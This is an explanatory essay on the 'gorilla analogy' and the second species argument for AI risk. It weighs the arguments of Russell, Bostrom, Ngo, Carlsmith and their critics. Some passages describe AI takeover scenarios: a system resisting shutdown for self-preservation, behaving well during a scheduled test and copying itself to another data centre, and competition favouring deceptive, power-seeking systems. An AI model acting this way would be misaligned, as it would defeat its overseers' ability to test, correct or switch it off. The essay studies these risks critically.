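# The Gorilla Analogy: Does Greater Intelligence Bring Power Over Others?

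## What the gorilla analogy says

The gorilla analogy compares the relationship between gorillas and humans with one that might develop between humans and more intelligent machines. Humans decide how much forest gorillas keep, and gorillas have no comparable power over humans. The usual explanation is that humans are more intelligent. Some writers on artificial intelligence (AI) infer that humans could lose control of their future in much the same way if they build machines more intelligent than themselves.

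The best-known version comes from Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, and co-author of one of the field's standard textbooks. In *Human Compatible* (2019), a book for general readers, he goes back some ten million years, to the time when the ancestors of the modern gorilla accidentally founded the genetic line that led to humans. He asks how gorillas feel about this. Their species now has "essentially no future beyond that which we deign to allow", a line that *Generative AI in Cybersecurity* (2024) quotes together with the moral Russell draws from it: humans do not want to find themselves in a similar situation with superintelligent machines. (A superintelligence is a system that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks.)

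Russell calls this difficulty the gorilla problem. He defines it, in a passage quoted in the Cato Institute's review of the book, as the open question of whether humans can keep "their supremacy and autonomy" in a world with much more intelligent machines. More than survival is at stake, since a gorilla living safely in a well-run reserve has still lost its autonomy.

The gorillas' ancestors had no idea what they were starting, whereas AI companies are trying to build very intelligent machines on purpose, a contrast Campanella draws in the Taipei Times (2024). Russell likens the arrival of superintelligent AI to that of a superior alien civilization, but adds that people "have some say" over AI, unlike aliens.

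### Earlier versions

The comparison predates the computer. Samuel Butler, a young English writer living in New Zealand, published "Darwin Among the Machines" in *The Press*, a Christchurch newspaper, on 13 June 1863. The date comes from a note in his *A First Year in Canterbury Settlement With Other Early Essays*. He signed the essay "Cellarius", as Osborne notes in *In New Zealand, the young Samuel Butler suggests the Darwinian rise*. Butler suggested that machines were evolving as living things do, and that man would in time become to the machine "what the horse and the dog are to man". He professed to be cheerful about it. He wrote that people on the whole treat their horses, dogs, cattle and sheep with great kindness, and that man would probably be better off under the machines than in his present wild state.

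Nine years later, Butler gave a darker version of the idea in his satirical novel *Erewhon* (1872), where the danger comes from dependence. People have multiplied with the help of their machines and cannot now give them up without "much present suffering", so they may let the machines supersede them until they rank no higher beside the machines than the beasts of the field rank beside people. Superior intelligence plays only a small part in this passage. Butler had also tried out the opposite picture in a letter to *The Press* in July 1865, describing machines as extensions of the human body rather than a competing species.

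Alan Turing, the British mathematician who laid much of the groundwork of computer science, made intelligence central to the argument. Around 1951 he gave a talk, *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*, on a BBC radio discussion programme broadcast from Manchester. He observed that thinking machines would not die and could grow cleverer by talking to one another. He concluded that people should sooner or later expect the machines "to take control", and he referred his listeners to *Erewhon*. Also in 1951, he remarked that even if people could keep the machines subservient by turning off the power at strategic moments, they should feel greatly humbled as a species.

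In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom wrote that the fate of gorillas now depends more on humans than on the gorillas themselves, and that the fate of humans would come to depend in the same way on a machine superintelligence. He attributed humans' position to their cleverer brains, since other animals have stronger muscles and sharper claws. In the book's preface, he called this advantage "modest" but wrote that it led to language, technology and complex social organization, and that it compounded as each generation built on the achievements of the last. He also identified one point in humanity's favour: "we get to make the first move."

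Russell's label came shortly afterwards, before his book. He used the phrase "the gorilla problem" in a TED talk, whose transcript on VoiceTube also contains Turing's remark about the off-switch. His research centre, the Center for Human-Compatible AI, posted a notice of the talk, *Stuart Russell at TED 2017* (2017), in May of that year. The more general name, "the second species argument", comes from *AGI safety from first principles* (2020) by the AI researcher Richard Ngo. ("AGI" stands for artificial general intelligence, roughly a machine with the breadth of human ability.) Ngo wrote that if AI systems become better than people at the tasks by which people keep control of the world, and do not want to obey, humanity might become only Earth's second most powerful "species". He thought the argument plausible but complained that this short form rests on several vague concepts, which he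 tried to replace with more careful premises.

### The argument in four lines

AI Impacts, a research group that studies the long-run prospects of AI, boiled the argument down further in *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk* (2024). In substance its version runs:

1. Humans dominate other animals mainly because of their superior abilities to think and to coordinate.
2. Therefore, if another "species" appears with abilities superior to those of humans, it will come to dominate humans in the same way.
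3. AI will in effect be such a species.
4. Therefore AI will dominate humans.

The conclusion follows logically from the two lines above it. An earlier step is weaker, because it generalizes from an explanation of one historical case, the rise of humans, to a rule about any species.

A companion page, AI Impacts' *Second species argument for AI x-risk* (2024), mentions only cognitive abilities and leaves out coordination. It describes human dominance over other animals more concretely: when both want the same land, the humans' wishes tend to prevail. It also draws a stronger conclusion, that humans will lose control over the future and that the future will then lose most of its value. The loss of value is an extra claim, since Butler's contented, horse-like humans have lost control, and Butler at least pretended to think them better off.

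The same page quotes people who have used the argument, including the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who likes it as a quick way to convey the worry but calls it "very far from airtight logic". Carlsmith's version starts from machines "more powerful than humans", whereas the four-line version has to establish that machines would have such power.

### What the terms mean

In this argument, intelligence means the ability to perform well on a wide range of cognitive tasks, whatever the performer's aims. Being better at one task is not enough, since calculators are better than every human at sums but do not dominate anyone, as AI Impacts notes among its objections. However, a more intelligent species need not be better at everything. In Sean Carroll's interview *Stuart Russell on Making Artificial Intelligence Compatible with Humans* (2020), Russell mentions that chimpanzees have considerably better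 short-term memory than people, even for strings of digits. Chimpanzees still have good reason to worry about human abilities.

Russell defines intelligence differently. He writes that humans are intelligent to the extent that their actions can be expected to achieve their objectives, and that the same goes for machines. He applies the idea even to *E. coli*, a gut bacterium that swims for longer when it senses rising glucose and so tends to find more of it. On this definition, a more intelligent being is very nearly one that gets more of what it wants, so intelligence and power are almost the same thing. On the task-based definition, the claim that good performance on cognitive tasks brings power is an empirical one that could be false. Some of the disagreement over the analogy comes from people shifting between these two definitions.

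Power is the ability to achieve one's aims, even when others resist. Dominance is a lasting position in which one party's aims prevail when they conflict with another's. A robber with a gun has power over a shopkeeper for two minutes, but not dominance. Humans have dominance over gorillas because when people want a road through the forest, they generally get it built, and this continues from year to year.

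Some social animals have a will to dominate, which is a drive to rank above others or to control them for its own sake. A farmer who clears a patch of gorilla forest does not need such a drive. He wants to grow a crop, and he may never think about gorillas. Clearing the land is an instrumental goal, one he pursues because it helps him reach another goal. Russell treats self-preservation as an instrumental goal for machines. The Cato Institute's review quotes him calling it "a useful subgoal of almost any original objective", since a machine that has been switched off can no longer complete its task.

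An agent is a system that chooses actions in pursuit of goals over many steps. A program that plans a journey, books it and rearranges it when the airline cancels a flight is at least a modest agent, while a program that adds up a column of figures is not one. A misaligned system has goals that conflict with what its makers or users want. Misalignment does not require malice, and in Russell's account it usually results from a badly chosen objective. If people put the wrong objective into a machine more intelligent than they are, Russell writes, "it will achieve the objective, and we lose."

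### The steps between the lines

The four lines give no reason to think that intelligence explains human dominance, rather than one of the many other differences between humans and gorillas. They also give no reason to think that the explanation carries over from animals to machines, which do not breed, compete for food or descend from a long line of survivors. The conclusion depends on two further conditions that the lines omit. The machines must be misaligned agents, because dominance shows itself only where aims conflict, and the people who build them must fail to prevent the outcome by building something else, correcting the system or shutting it down.

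Other writers state some of this explicitly. *Generative AI in Cybersecurity* introduces the gorilla problem with three conditions that must hold at once: a system at least as smart as the smartest human in every domain, a goal at odds with the preferences of almost everyone, and resistance to having the goal changed or the system shut down. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, described the conflict of aims when he said, in a remark AI Impacts quotes, that two species that want the same thing when only one can have it are going to have conflict. Bostrom, in the same collection, considers the makers' role by asking why the chimpanzees have not flicked humanity's off-switch. He answers that humans can anticipate threats and plan around them, and that a superintelligent agent would do this much better.

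To see how the steps fit together, suppose a city puts its electricity grid under the control of an AI system that plans better than any engineer. One cold week, there isn't enough power for both the homes and the data centres. If every step holds, the system keeps the data centres running, nobody manages to overrule it, and the residents, now in the gorillas' position, are left in cold homes.

Perhaps humans rule over gorillas because of tools, laws and knowledge that no single human brain could have produced, rather than because of intelligence. If so, power in the city depends on who controls the substations, the police and the budget. The council controls all of these, so the homes may stay warm even if the system's plans are brilliant. AI Impacts lists this objection, which credits human dominance to culture and stored information. It adds that greater intelligence does not seem to go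 with dominance among animals generally. For example, elephants are much more intelligent than beetles, but it is not clear that elephants have dominated them.

Someone else might accept that intelligence raised humans above gorillas but deny that it would do the same for software. On this view, the grid system is a very good instrument that the city owns, closer to Butler's extension of the body than to a rival species, and nobody goes without heat. A neighbouring entry in AI Impacts' list includes the objection that people do not generally seem to lose power by having software far superior to themselves, even when it makes many decisions in carrying out their will.

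The homes also stay warm if the system's aims agree with the residents'. In Carroll's interview, Russell attributes to two critics, the psychologist Steven Pinker and the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, the view that a sufficiently intelligent machine would by its nature act to people's benefit. This is a strong claim, and it is Russell's paraphrase of a view he considers unjustified. A critic could instead make the weaker claim that intelligence comes with no will to dominate. Whether that rules out conflict depends on whether a machine could come into conflict with people without such a will, as the farmer does with the gorillas.

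Finally, the council's engineers may find the faulty objective in testing and correct it, or disconnect the system from the grid. Those who say that people can just switch such machines off deny this last step. Russell, in *Scientific American*, replies that they talk as if superintelligent machines were too stupid to think of that possibility. But he also hopes to make the step false, by changing how AI is built. His warning is about machines that pursue a fixed objective. He wants to replace them with machines that remain uncertain about what people want, and that therefore ask permission, accept correction and allow people to switch them off.

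Another group, which Russell also mentions, rejects the claim, stated in the four lines, that machines of this kind will exist, so for them the question of who controls the grid doesn't arise.

Since the conclusion depends on every step, moderate doubts add up. A reader who gives each of the four unstated steps a chance of four in five, assuming that the ones before it hold, ends up at 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 41 percent. These numbers are only illustrative. Dismissing the general worry, however, requires showing that some step fails for every sufficiently capable machine that anybody builds, or at least for every one that could do lasting harm. The engineers of one city may have caught the fault in their own system, but that doesn't rule out the fault in others.

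## The case for the argument

The people who take the second species argument most seriously do not rest it on gorillas alone. Richard Ngo, who gave the argument its name, used *AGI safety from first principles* to replace the comparison with four premises:

1. People will build AIs that are much more intelligent than humans.
2. Those AIs will be autonomous agents with long-term, large-scale goals.
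3. By default, their goals will conflict with what people want.
4. Such agents would gain control of humanity's future.

He offers a reason for each premise and says which ones he trusts most.

### Ngo's four premises

Ngo uses "more intelligent" to mean better at using general cognitive skills to understand the world. In a 2022 podcast interview, *First Principles of AGI Safety with Richard Ngo*, Filan asked him whether intelligence is something a machine can simply have more of. Ngo admitted that nobody has a precise definition, but pointed out that the industrial revolution multiplied people's use of energy before anyone had a precise concept of energy. He is most persuaded by the observation that bigger and faster brains seem to get better at many things.

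Computers can be much bigger and faster than brains. Carlsmith (2021) compares the two in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, a report he wrote at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. Neurons fire at most a few hundred times a second, while a modern processor runs at about two billion cycles a second, roughly ten million times as fast. Light in an optical cable travels about a million times as fast as a signal in a nerve. A brain also has to fit inside a skull and run on about 20 watts, whereas a supercomputer can fill a warehouse. Intelligence also depends on good software, but these hardware differences make it unlikely that human intelligence is anywhere near the limit.

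Bostrom made a related point in a 2015 TED talk, *What Happens When Our Computers Get Smarter Than We Are?* He said that most people picture a scale of intelligence with the village idiot at one end and Albert Einstein far away at the other (quoted in *Nick Bostrom TED talk*, a notice from the Cambridge research centre CSER). He thinks the two are close together on any scale that matters for AI, so a machine that caught up with the village idiot would soon overtake Einstein.

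Ngo conveyed what such a machine could do by asking Filan's listeners to imagine 10,000 of the best scientists and technologists, all thinking 1,000 times as fast as normal. They would get through 500 years of thought in six months. Ngo conceded that they would find it much harder to engage with the outside world. A trial of a new wheat variety takes a season, no matter how fast the people running it think.

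Ngo is least sure of the second premise. He doesn't think a system acquires goals just by becoming intelligent enough, and he can imagine a language model that has no goals but can answer questions no human could. Still, he sees reasons to expect AI agents. A system that learns in a complicated environment, particularly one full of rivals, does better if it plans ahead and changes its plans when others interfere. Customers will also want such systems for work like running a company, which requires considering the effects of decisions years ahead.

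Developers can't easily train a system on projects that last for decades, so any large-scale goals would have to come from somewhere else. Ngo thinks goals learned in small settings may extend to larger ones, as they did in people. Evolution never favoured those who cared about other continents or distant centuries, yet some people now devote their lives to them. But he also notes that someone who wants a coffee could order ten, to be slightly surer that at least one arrives. Most people would never think of it, because they aren't trying to maximize the probability of having a coffee. An AI's goals might be limited in the same way, in which case it would have little use for power.

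Both examples come from human psychology, and Ngo worries that his arguments about goals rely too much on anthropomorphism. He sees no easy way around this, because the main reason to expect intelligent machines to matter so much is the history of humanity, and he thinks humans succeeded through a "relentless drive to survive and thrive" as well as intelligence. If he is right, the usual explanation of the gorillas' position is incomplete, and a machine with the intelligence but not the drive might not behave like a second species.

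But he also observes that humans did not need a grand plan to conquer the world. Many individuals each extended their influence a little, by inventing a slightly better tool or exploring slightly further. Perhaps a large population of AIs with modest ambitions could displace people in the same piecemeal way.

The phrase "by default" in the third premise means that the conflict of goals will arise unless people make a serious effort to prevent it. Ngo's reason is that human desires are complex and the existing tools for shaping an AI's goals are inadequate. His later report, *The alignment problem from a deep learning perspective* (2022), again considers it likely that AGIs would end up pursuing goals undesirable to people. It adds that researchers lack formal frameworks even for describing the problem, and gives this as a major reason to expect it to be difficult. The premise describes what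 would happen with existing tools, so it does not rule out a solution.

If the first three premises hold, Ngo expects the machines to gain control through superior intelligence, technology and coordination. Software has an advantage in coordination because an AI, unlike a human, could send a possible ally a copy of itself to inspect as evidence that it will keep its promises. In his account, the machines' chance of success depends on how fast AI develops, how well people can see what the systems are doing, how tightly people restrict the systems, and how well humans cooperate politically and economically. People have some influence over all of these factors, so the fourth premise depends on human choices as well as machine intelligence.

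Ngo is most confident in premise 1, followed by 4, 3 and 2, judging each premise on the assumption that the lower-numbered ones are true. In symbols, P(1) ≥ P(4 | 1, 2, 3) ≥ P(3 | 1, 2) ≥ P(2 | 1), where P(2 | 1) means the probability of premise 2 given premise 1. He gives no figures. He is more confident that very intelligent, misaligned agents would take control if they existed than that anyone will build them, so the high rank of premise 4 does not mean he thinks an AI takeover almost certain.

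Carlsmith did put figures on a similar argument, which has six premises and a deadline of 2070. His starting figures, each assuming the earlier premises, were:

| Premise | Probability |
|---|---|
| People can build capable, planning, strategically aware AI systems | 65% |
| They have strong incentives to do so | 80% |
| Systems that never seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than superficially attractive ones that do | 40% |
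| Some systems in use seek power in ways that cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe, one that destroys humanity's long-term potential | 95% |

Multiplying these gives about 5 percent, but in May 2022 Carlsmith raised his overall estimate to more than 10 percent. He and Ngo both defend the argument but see different weak points in it. Carlsmith gave less than even odds to the fifth line, which covers roughly the same ground as Ngo's premise 4, one of the two premises Ngo trusts most.

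### Why chimpanzees never found the off-switch

Many people respond to the fourth premise by saying that someone could turn the machines off. Bostrom addressed this in the same TED talk, using chimpanzees instead of gorillas for his comparison. He pointed out, in a passage quoted in The Daily Grail's *Philosopher Says We Should Begin Planning Now*, that a chimpanzee is about twice as strong as a fit man, pound for pound. That strength had not helped the chimpanzees, and he doubted that an off switch would help people.

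Bostrom gave two reasons, both reported in IBTimes UK's *AI expert Nick Bostrom*. The first is that people who depend on a system may be unable to turn it off without great harm to themselves. As an example, he asked where the off-switch to the internet was. This is close to Butler's worry in *Erewhon*, and it doesn't require a hostile machine. The second reason, which underlies his question about the chimpanzees and humanity's off-switch, is that a superintelligent agent would be an intelligent adversary, as humans were to the chimpanzees and the Neanderthals.

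Ordinary safety devices, such as fuses, guard against hazards that cannot plan around them. But suppose engineers intend to shut an AI system down if it behaves badly in a test on Friday. If the system can work out their intention, it could behave well on Friday, or copy itself to another data centre on Thursday. To the engineers, it would look much the same as a harmless system.

Carlsmith contrasts agents that seek power with accidents such as plane crashes and nuclear meltdowns. Such agents would work against the people trying to stop them, whereas the damage from an accident, however terrible, is passive. Radioactive contamination is hard to clean up, for example, but it doesn't try to spread or to avoid the cleaners. A good safety record with aircraft and power stations is therefore less reassuring than it seems.

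The comparison with chimpanzees leaves out an advantage that people have. Chimpanzees never had an off switch for humans or knew they might need one, whereas engineers start with control of the machine and can decide what to connect it to before it is able to plan against them. Bostrom's answer also assumes that the machine has something to gain by staying on, which would not be true of a system with no goals, or with goals that include accepting correction. His answer works well against someone who accepts Ngo's second and third premises but still treats the switch as a complete defence. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, makes the point more generally when he says that less intelligent things rarely control more intelligent ones.

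### Two bleaker versions

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute go much further than Ngo. They claim that if anyone builds a superintelligence using anything like current methods, everyone will die, and they call for a worldwide halt. They too begin with intelligence as humanity's special power, which they describe as the ability to predict and steer the world. Their main complaint is that companies grow AI systems rather than design them. Training adjusts an enormous set of numbers until the system performs well, and nobody can tell from those numbers what goals the system has acquired.

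Yudkowsky and Soares compare training with evolution to show how far a machine's wants could stray. Natural selection favoured people who ate energy-rich food and had children, and their descendants invented artificial sweeteners and contraception. In the same way, a machine trained to please its users might want something that overlapped with pleasing them only during training. Once it was far more capable than humans, it would pursue that thing using resources that people depend on. Yudkowsky and Soares do not claim to know how it would win, but they think the result is predictable, just as a novice's loss to a strong chess program is predictable even though nobody can foresee the moves.

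On this account, a superintelligence would not set aside a protected place for humans, as people have for gorillas. The conclusion requires the third premise to hold for practically every superintelligence that people might build with such methods, whereas Ngo claimed only a significant chance of disaster. The comparison with evolution supports Ngo's weaker claim better, because developers can test a system, retrain it or abandon it, while natural selection had no intentions and could not review and correct its results. Carlsmith finds the comparison between evolution and machine learning "somewhat sobering" but leaves open whether developers will have adequate control.

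Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, argues that the danger comes from competition. In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), he claims that natural selection operates wherever things vary and compete, and that it will operate on AI systems too. Companies and armed forces that hand work over to effective AIs will do better than rivals that hold back, so the systems that spread will tend to be the ones that replace people, gather power, and deceive when it helps them. He adds that selfish species usually have an advantage over species that are altruistic towards other species.

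In this version of the argument, no single laboratory has to make a disastrous mistake. A shipping firm might give its AI more authority every year because its competitors had done so, even if its managers regretted each step. But much depends on who selects the systems. Once people began choosing which wolves to breed, those that bit people did badly, and the result was dogs. If buyers and regulators choose AI systems mainly for obedience, competition could make them more obedient. Hendrycks has to assume that competitive pressure will usually outweigh the preference for obedient systems.

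### A proof or a warning

The analogy can serve as a proof that AI will dominate humans, or as a warning that people should be careful before they build something more intelligent than themselves. A proof requires every premise to be true, but a warning requires only that the premises could be true and that the loss would be very great. If the analogy is a warning, the builders have to show that their machine is safe, and their critics don't have to show that it will be disastrous.

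Carlsmith uses the analogy as a warning in a passage headed "Playing with fire", where he concludes that chimpanzees, given the choice and the power, should have been careful about building humans. He calls this argument "suggestive, but far from airtight". He points out that chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice but never controlled the fate of mice. Human control over other species also has limits, and people can dispute whether intelligence best explains that control. The difference he gives most weight is that chimpanzees did not deliberately steer human evolution, whereas humans will control many aspects of how they build and empower AI.

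Carlsmith thinks these objections leave intact the observation that intelligent agents can transform their surroundings on a scale that nothing else on Earth has matched. If people release much more of that force into the world, it seems reasonable to wonder how well they will control the results. He thinks the same caution would apply to new biological agents. To avoid winning the argument by definition, he uses "more intelligent" to mean better at such things as planning, learning and communicating, whereas Russell uses it to mean better at achieving objectives.

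Ngo reaches a similar position with an example he takes from Russell. Suppose a message from space announces that aliens will land on Earth some time in the next century. Even if people doubted that the message was genuine or that the aliens would be hostile, they should still put a great deal of effort into preparing. Ngo uses this example to distinguish how likely the second species argument is to be correct from how seriously to take it, which people often confuse. But he thinks it misleading to say that AI safety would still be a major priority if the probability of catastrophe were far below 1 percent, partly because a figure that low would suggest some basic confusion in the arguments. So the warning still needs some evidence, and it leaves open what the builders would have to show and to whom.

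Two and a half years after his report, Carlsmith (2024) returned to what happens when one species meets another in *Gentleness and the artificial Other*. The story of conflict presents the newcomer only as a competitor, and he wished there were more room for curiosity and care. He contrasted two documentaries. In one, a diver patiently befriends an octopus. In the other, Timothy Treadwell spends thirteen summers among grizzly bears in Alaska, often speaking of his love for them, until a bear kills and eats him and his girlfriend in 2003.

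Carlsmith thinks that Treadwell was right to treat the bears as fellow creatures but wrong to suppose that they felt the same way about him. The same mistake would be easier to make with AI, because developers train AI systems to seem human, whereas a bear is visibly not human. Carlsmith expects that some systems may also have incentives to seem more human than they are. A developer who had to prove a system safe could not do so by showing that it behaves politely.

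### Whether an analogy can be evidence

Barnett (2024), in *Against most, but not all, AI risk analogies*, objects to arguing about AI risk by analogy. He accepts that analogies can help explain an idea, but complains that people constantly mistake them for arguments and often intend them as arguments. As a result, he says, listeners come away believing that someone has a specific and credible model of AI when no such model exists.

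One of Barnett's examples is a remark by Ajeya Cotra, an AI risk researcher, who had compared training an AI to raising a lion cub or a baby chimpanzee that might tear off its keeper's face when it grew up. Barnett asked why she had chosen a chimpanzee and not a golden retriever. People raise both animals, and the choice between them determines the conclusion before any evidence about AI is considered. Replying to critics, he granted that the chimpanzee shows it is logically possible for an AI to seem friendly and turn out not to be, but he asked what reason there was to expect this after reasonably good training.

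Anyone who wants a different conclusion can usually find an analogy that supports it. The Institute for Law & AI's *AI is Like…* lists 55 analogies that people have proposed for AI, along with some of their policy implications, and reviews cases in which the choice of analogy affected internet regulation. It aims to make people more careful with analogies and does not argue for giving them up.

*Analogy bank for AI safety* describes the form of such an argument. If one thing has a certain consequence and a second thing is similar in the relevant ways, then the second has the same consequence. For example, cigarettes may do more harm than good and governments regulate them, so if AI is similar in that respect, governments should regulate AI too. In the gorilla analogy, the consequence is that the more intelligent party ends up controlling the other's fate. The relevant similarities would have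 to include whatever gave humans that control, and people disagree about what that was. Ngo's premises are best understood as an attempt to state the similarities so that critics can examine them one at a time.

Defenders of the analogy can best reply to Barnett by granting that analogies are weak evidence and asking what he would use instead. Nobody has yet observed a society living alongside machines that far exceed it in general intelligence, so every forecast has to extrapolate from something. Someone who expects AI to remain a tool, like navigation software, is also using an analogy, perhaps without noticing. If a comparison is made openly, others can at least see where it fails, as Carlsmith did with the mice.

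An analogy can also refute a general claim, even if the cases it compares are not closely alike. Humans control chimpanzees, which are physically stronger. If humans do so because they out-think them, this is a counterexample to the claim that a physically weaker party could never control a stronger one just by out-thinking it.

This reply justifies using the analogy to raise a possibility and to answer people who call that possibility absurd. It gives much weaker support for estimating a probability, because the rise of humans is a single case that defenders picked from a very large number of pairs of species, such as chimpanzees and mice. It also doesn't answer Barnett's question about training, which no comparison with apes can answer because apes never trained humans.

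## The objection that intelligence does not confer power

Humans may control gorillas because of something other than intelligence, or because of intelligence combined with several other things. Vinding, in *When Machines Improve Machines*, considers it simplistic to claim that intelligence is the only advantage people have over lions, because a person with a capable mind but no arms or legs could not escape a lion.

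An agent that wants to change the world needs materials or money, a position from which it can act, others who will help it, and enough time. Having more of one often can't make up for having none of another. A brilliant general without an army loses to a dull general with one. A critic who reasons this way can accept that machines will out-think everybody and still expect them to have no more power than a very good adviser, whose client can ignore the advice. The critic grants the first of Ngo's four premises and denies the last.

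The essay *against intelligence* goes further and describes power as "very unrelated to intelligence". One reader commented that "very" is much too strong, because a superintelligence with an internet connection could find security flaws that nobody else knew about, break into whatever computers it liked, and use them or make a great deal of money. (Far weaker systems can manage break-ins, as OpenAI's agents did at the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026.) If the reader is right, an agent can use intelligence to get the other things it needs, and the disagreement is about how much intelligence that takes.

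### Cats and emus

The programmer Maciej Cegłowski attacked Bostrom's book in *Superintelligence*, a talk he gave in Zagreb in October 2016. He asked how the physicist Stephen Hawking, who was almost completely paralysed, would get his cat into a cat carrier. Hawking could model the cat's behaviour and devote his whole career to feline motivation, but he could not make the cat go in if it did not want to. Cegłowski expected listeners to call the example unfair. He answered that an AI would also begin without a body, on a server somewhere, and would have to talk people into doing what it wanted. He then replaced Hawking with Einstein, who could use his arms. Einstein would have to resort to force, and the cat could fight back with its claws.

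Cegłowski also suspected that a very large gap in intelligence might make manipulation harder, because a machine far more intelligent than people might be unable to think like a person, just as people can't think like a cat. However, language models learn from an enormous amount of human writing and talk to people in their own language. Hawking got a great deal done by talking to people, and he could offer an assistant a salary, which he could not do with his cat.

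Cat owners also plan ahead instead of relying on a single confrontation. They leave the carrier out for a week with food in it, or shut the kitchen door first. They also decide what the cat eats, whether it breeds and when the vet puts it down. The cat can win the struggle at the carrier, which gives it a little power for an afternoon, but it isn't dominant because humans still set the terms of its life.

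Cegłowski's emu example comes from Western Australia, where in 1932 the army sent a major and two soldiers with two machine guns to kill emus that were ruining farmers' wheat. They gave up with most of the birds still alive. Cegłowski suggests a larger force, describing motorized troops with machine guns who lost to emus that scattered like guerrillas. Farmers later had more success with bounties and fences.

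The soldiers were intelligent enough, but there were too few of them, and nobody thought the job worth a larger army. This supports the critics' view that resources and effort limit what intelligence can achieve. But the example is less reassuring for people than it seems, because the emus had no say over how much land became wheat and were safe mainly because killing them wasn't worth the trouble.

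### Why the cleverest people do not rule

François Chollet, the engineer who created the Keras deep-learning library, made a more systematic case in his essay *The Implausibility of Intelligence Explosion*, dated 27 November 2017. In an intelligence explosion, a machine slightly more intelligent than people designs a better one, which designs a better one still, until machines are far more intelligent than people. The essay argues that this is implausible, but part of it is about power. If the brain alone determined how well someone solves problems, he argued, people with extremely high IQs would solve problems that others thought unsolvable and would take over the world, but they do neither.

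Chollet argued that intelligence works only as part of a larger system, which includes a body, an upbringing, tools and a civilization. "A smart human raised in the jungle is but a hairless ape," he wrote. He thought that the environment, not the brain, currently limits what people can do. By the same reasoning, a superhuman mind in a human body would probably achieve no more in the modern world than a clever person does.

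The computer scientist Scott Aaronson cited von Neumann, Newton and Einstein against the claim that extraordinary intelligence brings power over others. These men solved problems that had defeated everyone else. But Newton ended up running the Royal Mint, and Einstein turned down the largely ceremonial presidency of Israel. Their work greatly increased what humanity could do, but gave them much less power over other people than an ordinary head of government has.

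Psychologists have measured the connection in less exceptional people. Timothy Judge, Amy Colbert and Remus Ilies (2004), in *Intelligence and Leadership*, combined 151 independent samples from 96 sources and found a correlation of 0.21 between intelligence and leadership, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one. The correlation rose to 0.27 when they corrected for the narrow range of intelligence in many of the samples. Squaring 0.27 gives about 0.07, so differences in intelligence account for roughly 7 percent of the variation in leadership. The remaining 93 percent includes measurement errors that the corrections missed.

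Very high intelligence may even be a disadvantage for a leader. In *Can Super Smart Leaders Suffer From Too Much of a Good Thing?*, John Antonakis, Robert House and Dean Simonton (2017) gave an intelligence test to 379 middle managers, most of them in Europe, and collected ratings of their leadership from people who worked with them. The ratings rose with intelligence up to an IQ of about 120 and then fell. The researchers were testing a theory that the peak is about 1.2 standard deviations above the average intelligence of the leader's group. (A standard deviation measures spread and equals 15 IQ points in the general population.) One possible reason for the fall is that people find it hard to follow someone whose thinking is too far from their own.

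Swedish records show a clearer link between intelligence and political power. Ernesto Dal Bó and colleagues (2017), in *Who Becomes a Politician?*, compared politicians with the rest of the population, using tests that men took when they enlisted for military service. The politicians had higher cognitive scores on average, and psychologists had also rated them higher for leadership. They outscored their brothers, so family privilege can't be the whole explanation. But voters and parties choose politicians, and a machine would not need to be chosen to take control.

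Together, the studies support a modest version of Chollet's claim, that intelligence helps people to lead but other things matter more. Whether this applies to machines depends on how far the results extend beyond the range of intelligence among the people tested.

In MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that comparisons between people hardly extend at all to much greater intelligence, because human brains differ so little. Einstein's brain was not 100 times larger than other people's, and it did not run 10,000 times faster. He also could not have had much new mental machinery, because complex machinery has to be nearly universal in a species that reproduces sexually. If a complex ability needed ten genetic parts and half the population carried each one, only about one person in a thousand (0.5 to the power of 10) would have all ten,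 which is too few for natural selection to build the ability up. Yudkowsky compared humans to cars of a single make and model, with slightly different sizes and ornaments.

Among a hundred cars of one model, small differences between engines would hardly predict which car reached the next city first, because traffic and drivers would matter much more. A jet would still get there much sooner than any of the cars. Similarly, a correlation of 0.27 among humans is compatible with intelligence mattering a great deal when the differences in intelligence are much larger.

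Yudkowsky also applied the argument to chimpanzees. The cleverest chimpanzees do not build rockets, but it would have been a mistake to conclude from this that no human could walk on the Moon. His other example was AlphaGo Zero, a program from the AI company DeepMind that learned the board game Go by playing against itself. No human could have worked out the art of Go alone and then beaten the greatest masters, but the program did so in three days.

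These replies show that "no machine could rule the world" doesn't follow from "no clever person does", but they don't show that power keeps growing with intelligence. AlphaGo Zero could easily play a huge number of practice games, which nobody can do with wars or elections. And humans reached the Moon using knowledge accumulated over many generations, so part of the gap in power between humans and chimpanzees may be due to culture.

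### More than one kind of intelligence

The premise that machines will have more intelligence than people may not mean anything if intelligence is not a single quantity. The writer Kevin Kelly took this position in *The Myth of a Superhuman AI*, published in The Technium. If intelligence were a single quantity, he argued, people should be able to rank animals such as a parrot, an octopus, a blue whale and a gorilla by intelligence. No scientist has found such a ranking. Squirrels can remember where they buried several thousand acorns, which no human could do, but they are poor at most things humans do well. Kelly concluded that "smarter than humans" is a meaningless phrase and that AI systems will think differently from people, exceeding them in some respects and falling short in others. He added that every design involves trade-offs, so no mind can be the best at everything.

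Ed Felten, a computer scientist at Princeton, agreed that intelligence may have many dimensions but denied that this makes the comparison meaningless. In Princeton CITP's *Multiple Intelligences, and Superintelligence*, he gave the example of a centre fielder in baseball, who has to run, throw and hit. These are separate skills, but every major-league centre fielder is vastly better than Felten at all of them. He expected machines to overtake people gradually, in one dimension after another.

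Comparing minds on several skills gives only a partial ordering. If one mind scores (9, 8, 7) on three skills and another scores (4, 5, 2), the first is better however the skills are weighted. If the scores are (9, 1, 7) and (4, 5, 2), the answer depends on the weights. Kelly's objection applies to the second kind of case, which still describes most comparisons between people and AI. A recent paper, *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, quotes Bostrom on the same distinction. He accepted that bats, calculators and chess programs already surpass people at narrow tasks, but was more concerned about machines with enough general intelligence to replace humans in all areas.

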